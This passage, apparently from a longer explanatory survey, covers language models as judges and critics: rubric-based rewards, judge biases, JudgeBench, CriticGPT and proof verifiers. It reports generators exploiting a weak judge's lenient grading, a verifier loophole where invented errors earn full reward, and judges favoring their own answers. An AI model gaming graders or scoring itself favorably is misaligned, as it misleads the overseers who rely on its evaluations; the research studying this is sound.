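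The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or covered roughly the right topic. Making the generator larger did not help, since models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way.

The choice of judge matters even if the rubric stays the same, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They measured how much more probability the generator assigned to a rubric-guided answer when it was given the rubric than when it wasn't. This difference stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's scores stopped improving, while the weak judge's scores kept rising.

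#### Gaps in the rubric

A judge that applies the rubric correctly can still reward worse answers. In the medical experiment with the strong judge, a panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. When the same panel judged the answers as a whole, without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

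Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics rewarded answers too much for including things. About 90% of the weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on avoiding errors and other faults. It is easy to list facts that belong in an answer but hard to list every way it could be misleading or bloated. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and the panel's preferences are not human ones. They also ran each experiment only once.

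*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar pattern in science answers. Training with a rubric raised the answers' score for covering relevant material from 51.8 to 62.9, but made them far more repetitive. One judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, still preferred the trained model's answers in 262 of 300 comparisons. Another, GPT-5.6-luna, did not rate the extra coverage as worth the length. When judges disagree like this, someone has to decide what readers want, because applying the rubric more accurately cannot settle that question.

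Human preferences can help by shaping the rubric. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a model on human preferences to write a rubric for each research question. Report-writing models trained with its rubrics did better on a public benchmark than those trained with general human-written rubrics or with rubrics from GPT-5.

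## When did language models become usable as judges?

Judges also rank finished chatbots, which is a simpler job than supplying rewards. GPT-4 did this about as well as people in a study published in June 2023, three months after OpenAI released the model. But how far people could trust a judge depended on the task, and it still does in 2026.

### Automatic scores before GPT-4

The older automatic metrics compare a text with a reference, usually written by a person. BLEU (2002), designed for translation, measures how many of the text's short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE (2004), designed for summaries, measures how much of the reference's wording appears in the text. If the reference is "The company closed its Paris office", the sentence "The firm shut down its branch in France" means nearly the same but shares only two words with it, while "The company never closed its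 Paris office" contains every word of the reference and means the opposite. The mismatch between wording and meaning is worse for open-ended questions, because two excellent answers may have almost nothing in common. Someone also has to write a reference for every new question.

Learned metrics reduced the dependence on exact wording. BERTScore (2019) compares texts by their representations inside a language model, so it can give credit for synonyms, but it still needs a reference text. UniEval (2022) uses a trained model to answer questions about a text's quality.

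Early in 2023, researchers began to use general language models as evaluators without training them for the task. GPTScore rated a text by the probability a model assigned to it, on the assumption that better texts are more probable. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) instead asked GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for a rating, giving it a description of the task and a criterion such as coherence. The model wrote a list of evaluation steps, then applied them and gave a score, for example from 1 to 5. Models often gave most texts the same whole number, so the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. GPT-4's probabilities were not available, so they estimated them from 20 sampled ratings.

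The table gives the rank correlation between each evaluator's scores and human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Evaluator | Quality of news summaries | Conversation | Factual consistency of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.165 | 0.244 | 0.156 |
| BERTScore | 0.225 | 0.273 | 0.256 |
| UniEval | 0.474 | 0.417 | 0.575 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.401 | 0.585 | 0.461 |
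| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.514 | 0.588 | 0.611 |

GPT-4 did best on all three tasks. GPT-3.5 matched it on conversation but did worse than UniEval on both summary tasks, so how capable a model had to be to work as a judge already depended on the task. However, a correlation of 0.5 or 0.6 only shows that GPT-4 was better than earlier metrics. Whether it could replace a human rater also depends on how closely human raters agree with each other.

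Liu and colleagues also found a possible bias. GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores than summaries by freelance writers, even where people preferred the writers' versions. GPT-4 may score summaries by criteria similar to those GPT-3.5 follows when writing them. But people barely agreed with each other on these comparisons, so it is hard to tell which scores were wrong.

### GPT-4 and human voters

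Zheng and colleagues supplied the missing comparison with human agreement, using human votes collected in two ways. For MT-Bench, people voted on chatbots' answers to 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories. For example, a chatbot has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. The other votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put the same question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month.

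The researchers described three formats for a judge, which can also be combined.

- **Pairwise comparison.** The judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows quickly: 6 chatbots make 15 pairs, and 60 make 1,770.
- **Single-answer grading.** The judge scores each answer separately, out of 10. This is cheaper but may miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the judge changes.
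- **Reference-guided grading.** The prompt also contains a solution to the question, which is useful for math.

Six chatbots answered the MT-Bench questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers in both orders. An answer won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times, and any other result counted as a tie.

| Comparison on MT-Bench | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Chance |
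|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, ties excluded | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| First answers, ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Follow-up answers, ties excluded | 85% | 82% | 50% |
| Follow-up answers, ties included | 66% | 67% | 33% |

GPT-4 agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other. Single-answer grading agreed with people about as often when ties were excluded, but slightly less often when ties were included.

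GPT-4 could agree with labelers more often than they agreed with each other if it made fewer random mistakes than they did. If all mistakes were independent, these figures would mean that each labeler was right about 89% of the time and GPT-4 about 94%. But the calculation fails if GPT-4 and the labelers share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, because shared mistakes count as agreement.

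Excluding ties could also make a judge look better than it is if it reaches a firm verdict only in easy cases. That doesn't seem to explain the result here, since for first answers the exclusion removed 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and a person and a similar 34% of those between two people.

GPT-4's agreement with people depended on which chatbots it was comparing, rising from about 70% when the two were similarly good to nearly 100% when one was far better. The six chatbots ranged from GPT-4 itself to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, so many of the comparisons were easy. A developer comparing two versions of the same model should expect agreement closer to 70%.

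A chatbot's score from the judge could also rise a lot without the chatbot knowing much more. When the researchers trained LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 conversations, its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. The training had mostly taught it a style of answering that GPT-4 and people rate highly.

### Was there a threshold?

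Zheng and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, so their results allow a rough check of whether judging ability appeared suddenly with GPT-4.

To test for position bias, they sampled two GPT-3.5 answers to each question and asked every judge to compare them in both orders. To test for length bias, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information. They then put the rephrased items in front of the originals, so a list of five items became a list of ten. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version.

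| | Claude-v1 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict after swapping the answers | 23.8% | 46.2% | 65.0% |
| Favored whichever answer came first | 75.0% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Preferred the padded list | 91.3% | 91.3% | 8.7% |
| Agreement with Arena users, ties excluded | 84% | 83% | 87% |
| Agreement with Arena users, ties included | 53% | 54% | 64% |

The padded lists suggest a threshold, since they fooled two judges 21 times out of 23 each and GPT-4 only twice. The results of swapping the order of the answers suggest steady improvement instead. Three judges from two companies are too few to distinguish a threshold from rapid but gradual improvement.

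The swap test is also an imperfect measure of ability. The two answers came from the same model and were sometimes indistinguishable even to people. Claude-v1 failed partly because it preferred the name "Assistant A", and renaming the assistants in the prompt raised its consistency from 23.8% to 56.2%. Three worked examples raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, though the researchers warned that a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

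When both the user and the judge picked a winner, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 agreed with the user almost equally often. Both picked a winner in 63% of comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge, 51% with GPT-3.5 and 48% with Claude-v1. A researcher could therefore have used GPT-3.5 as a judge some months before GPT-4 by running every comparison with the answers in both orders and discarding the inconsistent verdicts. That would have left a verdict on roughly half the pairs, presumably the easier half. Padding would still have been a problem, because a judge can prefer the longer answer in both orders.

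### Misgrading problems it could solve

Even GPT-4 failed at some simple grading tasks. Zheng and colleagues showed it two weak chatbots' answers to ten math questions, in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. Some of these questions were elementary, and GPT-4 solved them when asked separately, but the wrong answers in the prompt misled it.

The researchers tried two remedies. In one, GPT-4 worked out its own solution before grading, with the chatbots' answers still in view. Failures fell to 6 of 20, but GPT-4 often copied a chatbot's mistake into its own working. In the other, GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate prompt, without seeing any answers, and was then given its solution as a reference for grading. Failures fell to 3 of 20, even though GPT-4 had received no outside knowledge.

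GPT-4 could produce the right answer but did not use this ability when it evaluated a wrong one, which runs against the 2018 assumption that evaluating is easier than producing. It failed in 70% of trials with the default prompt and in 15% with a different procedure. The sample is tiny, but the effect is large enough to matter for forecasting, because anyone who had measured only the default prompt would have badly underestimated GPT-4 as a judge.

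The remedy works only on problems that the judge can solve, because a judge with its own reference mostly checks whether an answer matches its solution. If that solution is wrong, the judge may reject right answers.

### Harder pairs

By 2024, developers were using judges on problems where an ordinary voter could not reliably tell which answer was right. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) replaced human votes with known solutions. They had GPT-4o answer difficult exam questions, logic puzzles, competition math and programming problems several times each. They kept the questions it answered correctly on only some attempts and paired a right answer with a wrong one, producing 350 pairs. Because both answers in a pair came from the same model, their style gave a judge little help in picking the right one.

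With a simple prompt, GPT-4o chose correctly on 50.9% of the pairs. The scoring was stricter than Tan and colleagues' comparison with random guessing suggests, because the judge saw each pair in both orders and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong. A judge that tossed a coin each time would score 25%, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero. A score of 51% could therefore come from a judge that recognizes the right answer in about half the pairs and follows position in the rest. That is still a poor result for a model that was then among the strongest.

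The table shows scores with a better prompt, which tells the judge to write its own answer first.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 73.1% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.9% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
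| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100.0% | 80.9% |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Letting o3-mini reason for longer raised its score by ten points. Most of the gain came in reasoning and coding, while the math and knowledge scores rose by less than five points each.

Tan and colleagues also had four models solve the problems themselves. Overall, each model was about as accurate at judging as at solving. GPT-4o scored 56.6% as a judge and 54.6% as a solver, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% and 64.6%. The gaps were large in some subjects. GPT-4o was better at judging math than at solving it (75.0% compared with 58.9%) but worse at judging code than at writing it (59.5% compared with 73.8%). The other three models showed the same pattern. These figures don't measure the generation-evaluation gap, because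 a judge chooses between two answers while a solver may have to produce its own. But they do suggest that judges improve on hard problems largely because they get better at solving them.

Judges had particular trouble with their own mistakes. When the researchers built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. Kadavath and colleagues had similarly found in 2022 that models judged weaker models' answers more easily than their own.

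The JudgeBench scores stop with models from early 2025. Later models are much better at solving such problems, so they would probably score higher. Newer tests are designed to be hard in other ways. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on pairs of whole conversations about a document. One conversation in each pair contains a single planted flaw, such as an invented answer or a later turn that contradicts an earlier one. The judge must identify the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and which of seven types the flaw is. If the conversations have five turns, a random guess has a 1 in 70 chance of being right, so a judge can hardly score well by picking the better conversation for the wrong reason.

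Tang and colleagues compared 21 recent judges, whose ratings spanned nearly 1,200 points on an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. On the usual version of that scale, the strongest judge's odds of judging a given pair correctly would be about a thousand times the weakest's. Some freely available models outranked leading commercial ones. Weaker judges tended to assign flaws to a single category, and rewriting the prompt did not make a middling judge as good as the best ones at the same cost.

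The wording of a prompt can still make a judge less accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), accuracy fell from 100% to 98% for GPT-5.5 and from 99.6% to 82.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro when a long prompt replaced a basic one.

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges are still biased by the order, length and formatting of answers, and that a judge may score one answer higher but choose the other in a direct comparison. Larger models were not always better judges. On a set of human-labeled comparisons, DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, agreed with people 65% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B agreed 70% of the time.

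Yang and colleagues tried to train these faults out of a model with 8 billion parameters. The model first learned to apply explicit criteria, then learned from pairs of judgments to ignore changes in order, length and format, and finally was rewarded for consistent results in scoring and comparison. Its agreement with people rose from 69.6% to 76.8%, compared with 72.8% for a general model with 72 billion parameters. Since the training targeted judging directly, this is evidence that some failures of general models come from a lack of practice at the task.

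### Choosing one answer is harder than ranking models

A judge can rank models well even if many of its individual verdicts are wrong. Suppose model A gives a better answer than model B to 60% of questions, and the judge picks the better answer 65% of the time. Model A then wins 53% of the judge's comparisons. Over 1,000 questions, A would finish ahead about 97% of the time. But a person who uses the same judge to choose between two answers would get the worse one 35% of the time.

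In March 2026, Landesberg found that GPT-5's scores correlated fairly well with the reference scores overall, but that it picked the best of four answers to a prompt only 31.6% of the time, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. In 99% of cases, two or more answers tied for the top score.

Landesberg then compared five other judges on 500 prompts. The last column shows how much of the possible improvement over a random choice each judge achieved.

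| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation among answers to one prompt | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Every judge looked better on overall correlation than on selecting among answers. GPT-5.2 was useful on both measures, so poor selection is not an inherent limit of judges. But a high overall correlation did not guarantee good selection. In the small pilot where all four answers came from the same generator, the overall correlation was 0.70 and the judge achieved only 2.2% of the possible gain from selection. That percentage is very uncertain because the pilot had only 24 prompts.

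Landesberg recalibrated each judge's scores against the reference scores, which raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the judges' choices of answer almost unchanged. An adjustment that preserves the order of the scores cannot change which answer comes first. Landesberg considers overall agreement a reasonable test for judges that rank whole models, as long as the judge is also checked for bias, because averaging over many prompts does not remove a systematic preference.

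### Do judges favor their own answers?

A judge might systematically prefer its own writing. Zheng and colleagues found hints of this in 2023. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and the researchers had too little data to determine whether the models were biased toward their own answers.

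Recent studies find that many models prefer their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and ranked all the answers, including their own. Each judge placed its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions out of eight on average. Even judges whose answers were among the worst did this. The quality of the answers, their order and the medical specialty did not explain the difference.

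A judge can favor its own answers without recognizing them. If a model gets 12 as the answer to a problem, it will write 12 and later mark 12 as correct, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tried to remove this effect by using other models of similar ability as a baseline. On a set of math problems, the measured self-preference fell by 98.76% on average, so nearly all of it had come from the judges' uncertainty about the right answer. On MMLU, though, seven of eleven models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

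*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favored their own answers when they graded against a detailed rubric. The bias grew with answer length on medical and programming tasks, perhaps because long answers are harder to evaluate. It was also much stronger for programming answers that the judge identified as its own. Familiar wording, meaning text that the judge can easily predict, explained only part of the bias.

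Excluding a model's own answers from those it judges may not be enough, because judges can also favor models from the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies that found this, and warns that a simple comparison can fail to separate such favoritism from a real difference in quality.

Reference answers are a less certain remedy for self-preference than for errors in grading math. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied judges that can also process images, found that providing references significantly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's self-preference in most cases. The source of the reference probably matters. The reference that helped GPT-4 in 2023 was its own solution. If a judge grades its own answers this way, the answer and the reference may contain the same mistake, so a reference from a person or an unrelated model is safer.

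### What judges do now

Researchers now routinely use language models to score benchmarks, and the better studies check whether a different judge would change the result. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) used a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to grade much stronger ones. Regrading all 615 questions with small models from Anthropic and OpenAI did not significantly change how the stronger models compared.

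This kind of agreement is weaker when models perform similarly. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), three judges from different companies scored models on the same 1,000 tasks, which required using software tools. The judges' average pass rates ranged from 62.3% to 65.4%, and they mostly ranked the models in the same order. But Claude Opus 4.7 came second with one judge, third with another and fifth with the last. Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge that ranked it fifth, so self-preference does not explain the disagreement. These judges may not be able to reliably rank leading models that differ by only a few points.

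Some judges now gather evidence before they decide. *GREP* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to evaluate computer-generated 3D rooms. The model looks for possible problems, such as a desk chair on the wrong side of the desk, then measures distances or requests another camera angle. Its verdicts agreed with the majority of human raters 87% of the time. In the open-room test, it scored layouts by GPT-6 Astra and two Claude models above its own.

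Language-model judges of specialist work still need to be checked against human experts. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal work, compared three candidate judges with human experts and used the one whose scores best matched the experts' scores. *FrontierFinance* (2026) found that a rubric raised a judge's correlation with expert graders from 0.20 to 0.62 on long financial tasks. Even with the rubric, the judge consistently scored the models' work higher than the experts did.

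## When did model-written critiques begin to help human reviewers?

Model-written critiques helped people find flaws in short summaries in 2022 and bugs in code by June 2024. But a person has to check each of a critic's claims, which takes time, and a false claim can mislead them. McAleese and colleagues therefore wanted CriticGPT to find more bugs and raise fewer false alarms. They started from GPT-4, a much stronger model than those behind the 2022 critics, and trained it using people's rankings of critiques, whereas the earlier critics had learned by imitation.

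### Training on planted bugs

Contractors often disagree about which of two critiques of a program is better. They may not know whether an obscure complaint is right, and they cannot penalize a critique for missing a bug that they also missed. To avoid these problems, McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant bugs in programs and then rank critiques of those bugs.

1. A contractor takes code written by ChatGPT, edits it to introduce a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had found it in a review. They also check that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
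2. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one based on their own description of the bug. They rate each from 1 to 7 on several questions, such as whether it mentions the planted bug, whether it contains trivial complaints or invented problems, and how good it is overall.
3. The overall ratings train a preference model, which then supplies the reward for training the critic.
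4. When the critic reviews new code, a search procedure generates 28 critiques and picks one.

In one example, a user asks for a function that opens only files inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT points out that this is insecure, because files in a folder such as "/safedir2" would also pass the check. The critique also overstates how serious other issues in the code are.

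The search relies on the format of the critiques, in which every comment belongs to a quoted passage of code. It makes the critic quote a passage, samples four continuations, and keeps the two with the highest preference scores. Then it makes the critic quote another passage, and so on for four rounds. Among all the critiques, it selects the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda h$$

where *r* is the preference model's score, *h* is the number of quoted passages and *λ* is a bonus for each passage. Suppose one critique quotes two passages and scores 1.0, while another quotes five and scores 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 the short one wins by 1.2 to 0.9, and with a bonus of 0.3 the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. A longer critique is more likely to mention the real bug and also more likely to contain a false claim. The bonus lets researchers adjust this trade-off without retraining the critic,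 though McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for labeling.

### CriticGPT against paid reviewers

The researchers tested critiques of planted bugs and of natural bugs, which were errors that ChatGPT had made by itself and a contractor had already noticed. The natural bugs were typically less severe and easier for people to find. The table shows which critiques of natural bugs contractors preferred when they did not know who had written each critique.

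| First critique by | Second critique by | Preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT | A contractor alone | 62.8% |
| A contractor with CriticGPT's help | A contractor alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT | ChatGPT | 62.7% |

CriticGPT beat both contractors and ordinary ChatGPT by the same margin, which suggests that ChatGPT's critiques were already about as good as the contractors'. This comparison is indirect and assumes that the raters' preferences were consistent.

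CriticGPT and ChatGPT both caught substantially more planted bugs than human contractors did, and raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The contractors could run the code and consult manuals, and the people who planted the bugs had tried to choose ones that a critic sometimes misses.

McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments. Some also didn't know particular Python libraries, and some bugs were hard to spot. Other people could surely outperform the models, as the researchers acknowledge. But these contractors came from the group that labeled ChatGPT's training data, so they are the right comparison for a critic meant to improve such labels.

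Contractors working with CriticGPT started from its critique. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own. The resulting critiques were much more comprehensive than those contractors wrote alone. They were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer trivial complaints and invented problems, so the contractors contributed mostly by removing the critic's mistakes. Contractors working alone invented the fewest problems.

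CriticGPT also found problems outside code. The researchers ran a version without the search on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of them unrelated to programming. When the critic reported a problem, someone reviewed the answer again with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated supposedly flawless answers without a critique, 6% received similarly low ratings.

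The 24% covers only answers where the critic had reported a problem, and those answers were probably worse than average, so these percentages do not mean that a critique makes a reviewer four times as likely to notice a flaw. Flagging answers for a second look may have helped as much as explaining what was wrong with them. Some reviewers may also have believed false criticisms.

### Stronger models or better training data?

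ChatGPT caught more planted bugs than the contractors despite having no special training in criticizing code, which suggests that finding bugs mainly required a stronger model. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, so a model that could do this may have existed for up to 15 months before anyone published the test. The gap may have been shorter because OpenAI kept improving ChatGPT during that time.

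Two further experiments support this explanation. Larger models in the GPT-4 family missed fewer planted bugs than smaller ones. The researchers also trained discriminators to detect code that someone had tampered with. Small discriminators performed poorly, and performance improved smoothly with size.

But training also made a large difference. McAleese and colleagues estimated from the trend across sizes that an ordinary ChatGPT would need around 30 times as much pre-training compute (the computation a model uses while it learns to predict text) to miss as few planted bugs as CriticGPT did without the search. If the compute behind leading models grew fourfold a year, say, it would take about two and a half years to get the same improvement from larger models alone.

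The researchers call this extrapolation naive, and it probably overstates the benefit of the training because the test used the same kind of bugs as the training data. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without the search could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT. It made fewer false claims, but it had also learned to leave out many types of error that contractors rarely planted. In a fairer comparison, with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training, CriticGPT without the search found more of the natural bugs and raised fewer false alarms.

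Critics trained only on critiques of unaltered code, with no planted bugs, did much worse on both kinds of bug. GPT-4 rated the critiques in this experiment in place of humans. McAleese and colleagues suspect that contractors disagreed too often when they had no known bug to refer to, and that this made the preference model worse.

Collecting the data required no technical advance, since contractors could have planted bugs years earlier. But the data would have been less useful with a weaker model, because reinforcement learning strengthens critiques that a model already writes some of the time, and a small model would rarely have found a subtle bug. The most plausible explanation is that both the model and the data mattered. GPT-4 could already find bugs, and the new training data then made its critiques accurate enough that raters clearly preferred them to those of paid reviewers.

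The discriminators were a poor guide to which bugs the critics could catch, so they did not provide a new measurement of the discriminator-critique gap, which Saunders and colleagues had found to be positive for summaries. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug around 54% of the time, though they may have had an advantage because they can make several guesses. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a discriminator does not bring out everything a model can detect, and they left the gap for later research.

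### Where critiques did not help

Critiques did not significantly help people reach the right verdict in an experiment that measured this directly. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two ChatGPT solutions to a difficult competition-style programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with or without a critique of each. They could not run the code.

This experiment used an early critic, without the search. The researchers suspect that it also had too little computation, because they sampled many solutions to get one that passed but only one critique per solution. In 2022, model-written critiques had also barely helped people choose between two answers, so a critic that helps people list bugs does not necessarily help them make the comparisons used in training.

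McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs leads to better labels and thus to a better model. Testing this would have required training one model with critic-assisted labels and another without, which was too expensive. The assumption could be wrong if critics introduce biases, because training may amplify a consistent bias in the labels. The tests also used only short pieces of code, with no multi-file programs, and did not cover bugs spread over many lines. Even with CriticGPT, the rate of invented bugs and trivial complaints remained quite high.

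When OpenAI announced its CriticGPT research in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the company said it was starting to integrate such critics into its labeling. In a later OpenAI post, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues wrote that CriticGPT had influenced their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Maja Trębacz had also worked on CriticGPT.

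### Critics that grade proofs

DeepSeek came closer to the missing test by training a model on a critic model's verdicts. A program can check a numerical answer but not an ordinary written proof. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observed in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious logical errors.

The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. A complete proof received 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. They then trained a critic, which they call a verifier, to list the problems in a proof and score it. If the critic used the right format, its reward was 1 − |*s′* − *s*|, where *s* was the expert's score and *s′* was the critic's.

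This reward has a loophole. A critic that misses the real error in a flawed proof can still earn the full reward by inventing another error and giving the right score. In CriticGPT's training, the contractor would notice such a mistake because they knew where the bug was. Shao and colleagues instead trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. The critic's reward became

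$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (1 - |s' - s|) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where *R*<sub>meta</sub> is the meta-verifier's rating of the critique. A critique that the meta-verifier rates 0 now earns nothing, even if its score for the proof is right. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. Since the meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and these ratings, the critic may have partly learned to satisfy the meta-verifier.

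The researchers then used the critic's scores as the reward for a proof generator. As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and took experts longer to find. To save time, the researchers showed the experts several critiques of each proof, much as OpenAI had done with contractors. They noticed that checking a reported error is easier than finding one, so they had the meta-verifier check reported errors as well.

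In this automatic version, the critic writes many critiques of a proof, and the meta-verifier checks each reported error several times. If enough of the critiques that give the lowest score pass the check, the proof gets that score. If no critique contains a confirmed error, the proof counts as correct. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the critic finds a subtle error in 10% of its attempts and reports a nonexistent error in 5% of its attempts on a sound proof. With 64 independent attempts, it is about 99.9% likely to find the real error, but it will also report at least one false error in about 96% of sound proofs. More attempts therefore help only if a separate check filters out the false reports.

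Shao and colleagues first used critiques to help human reviewers. In the last two rounds of training, critiques replaced the reviewers, and all labels were automatic. The team reports that these labels agreed well with expert judgments.

Learning to write proofs did not by itself teach the generator to check them. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. They then based 24% of its reward on the quality of its self-assessment, so that reporting an error in its proof earned more than denying it. In a later test, the proofs that the trained generator rated highest among 32 attempts were much better than its average proof. The critic used to train the generator also graded that test, so the result could exaggerate the improvement.

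The competition results are stronger evidence because human experts graded them. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. To do so, it wrote 64 proofs of each problem and 64 critiques of each proof, then rewrote the best proofs in up to 16 rounds. Labels from a critic can evidently support training at a high level in mathematics, but it is hard to say how much the critic contributed without a comparable model trained only on human labels.

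### Reviewing code at software companies

Programmers usually have colleagues review a change before it becomes part of the code. Some companies used models for part of this work even before CriticGPT. By May 2024, for example, Google was using AutoCommenter to comment on code that didn't follow recommended practices, a narrower job than a full review. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) estimates that developers resolved about 40% of its comments.

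Developers can accept many of a review bot's comments without reviews becoming faster. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) studied a company where developers accepted 73.8% of the bot's comments. After the company introduced the bot, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. The effect varied, and in one project the time fell by about half. Longer reviews could mean that developers were fixing more problems or spending time on comments that didn't matter.

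Trębacz and colleagues describe how OpenAI decided which comments are worth making. Its reviewer should report a problem if the expected benefit is greater than the cost of checking it and the damage from a false alarm:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose a programmer takes five minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm wastes another ten. If a real bug would waste an hour, the comment is worthwhile when it has at least a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would waste only ten minutes, the chance has to be at least 75%. OpenAI therefore accepted that its reviewer would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. For the automatic checks it uses in training, where a false alarm doesn't waste a programmer's time, it accepted more false alarms in order to catch more bugs.

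A model reviewer also needed access to more than the changed lines. When GPT-5 saw only the changes in a pull request, it found many important bugs but raised many false alarms. It found more of the important bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it could also read the rest of the program and run code, and training it specifically for code review improved it further. In 2024, CriticGPT lacked this access as well as a stronger underlying model and better training data.

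By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The rate was 53% for pull requests by people and 46% for those written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding model. OpenAI considers the reviewer similarly effective on both groups, although they may contain different kinds of changes.

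The company also tested the reviewer on bugs that people had already confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs, even when it used a small fraction of the computation that had gone into writing the code. As researchers reduced its computation, its performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. This is a concern because models are writing a growing share of the code that needs review.

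Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a more expensive system in which several models look for bugs in parallel and then check each other's findings. The average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25. After Anthropic introduced the system, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The system found something in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50 lines. A person still decides whether to approve each change.

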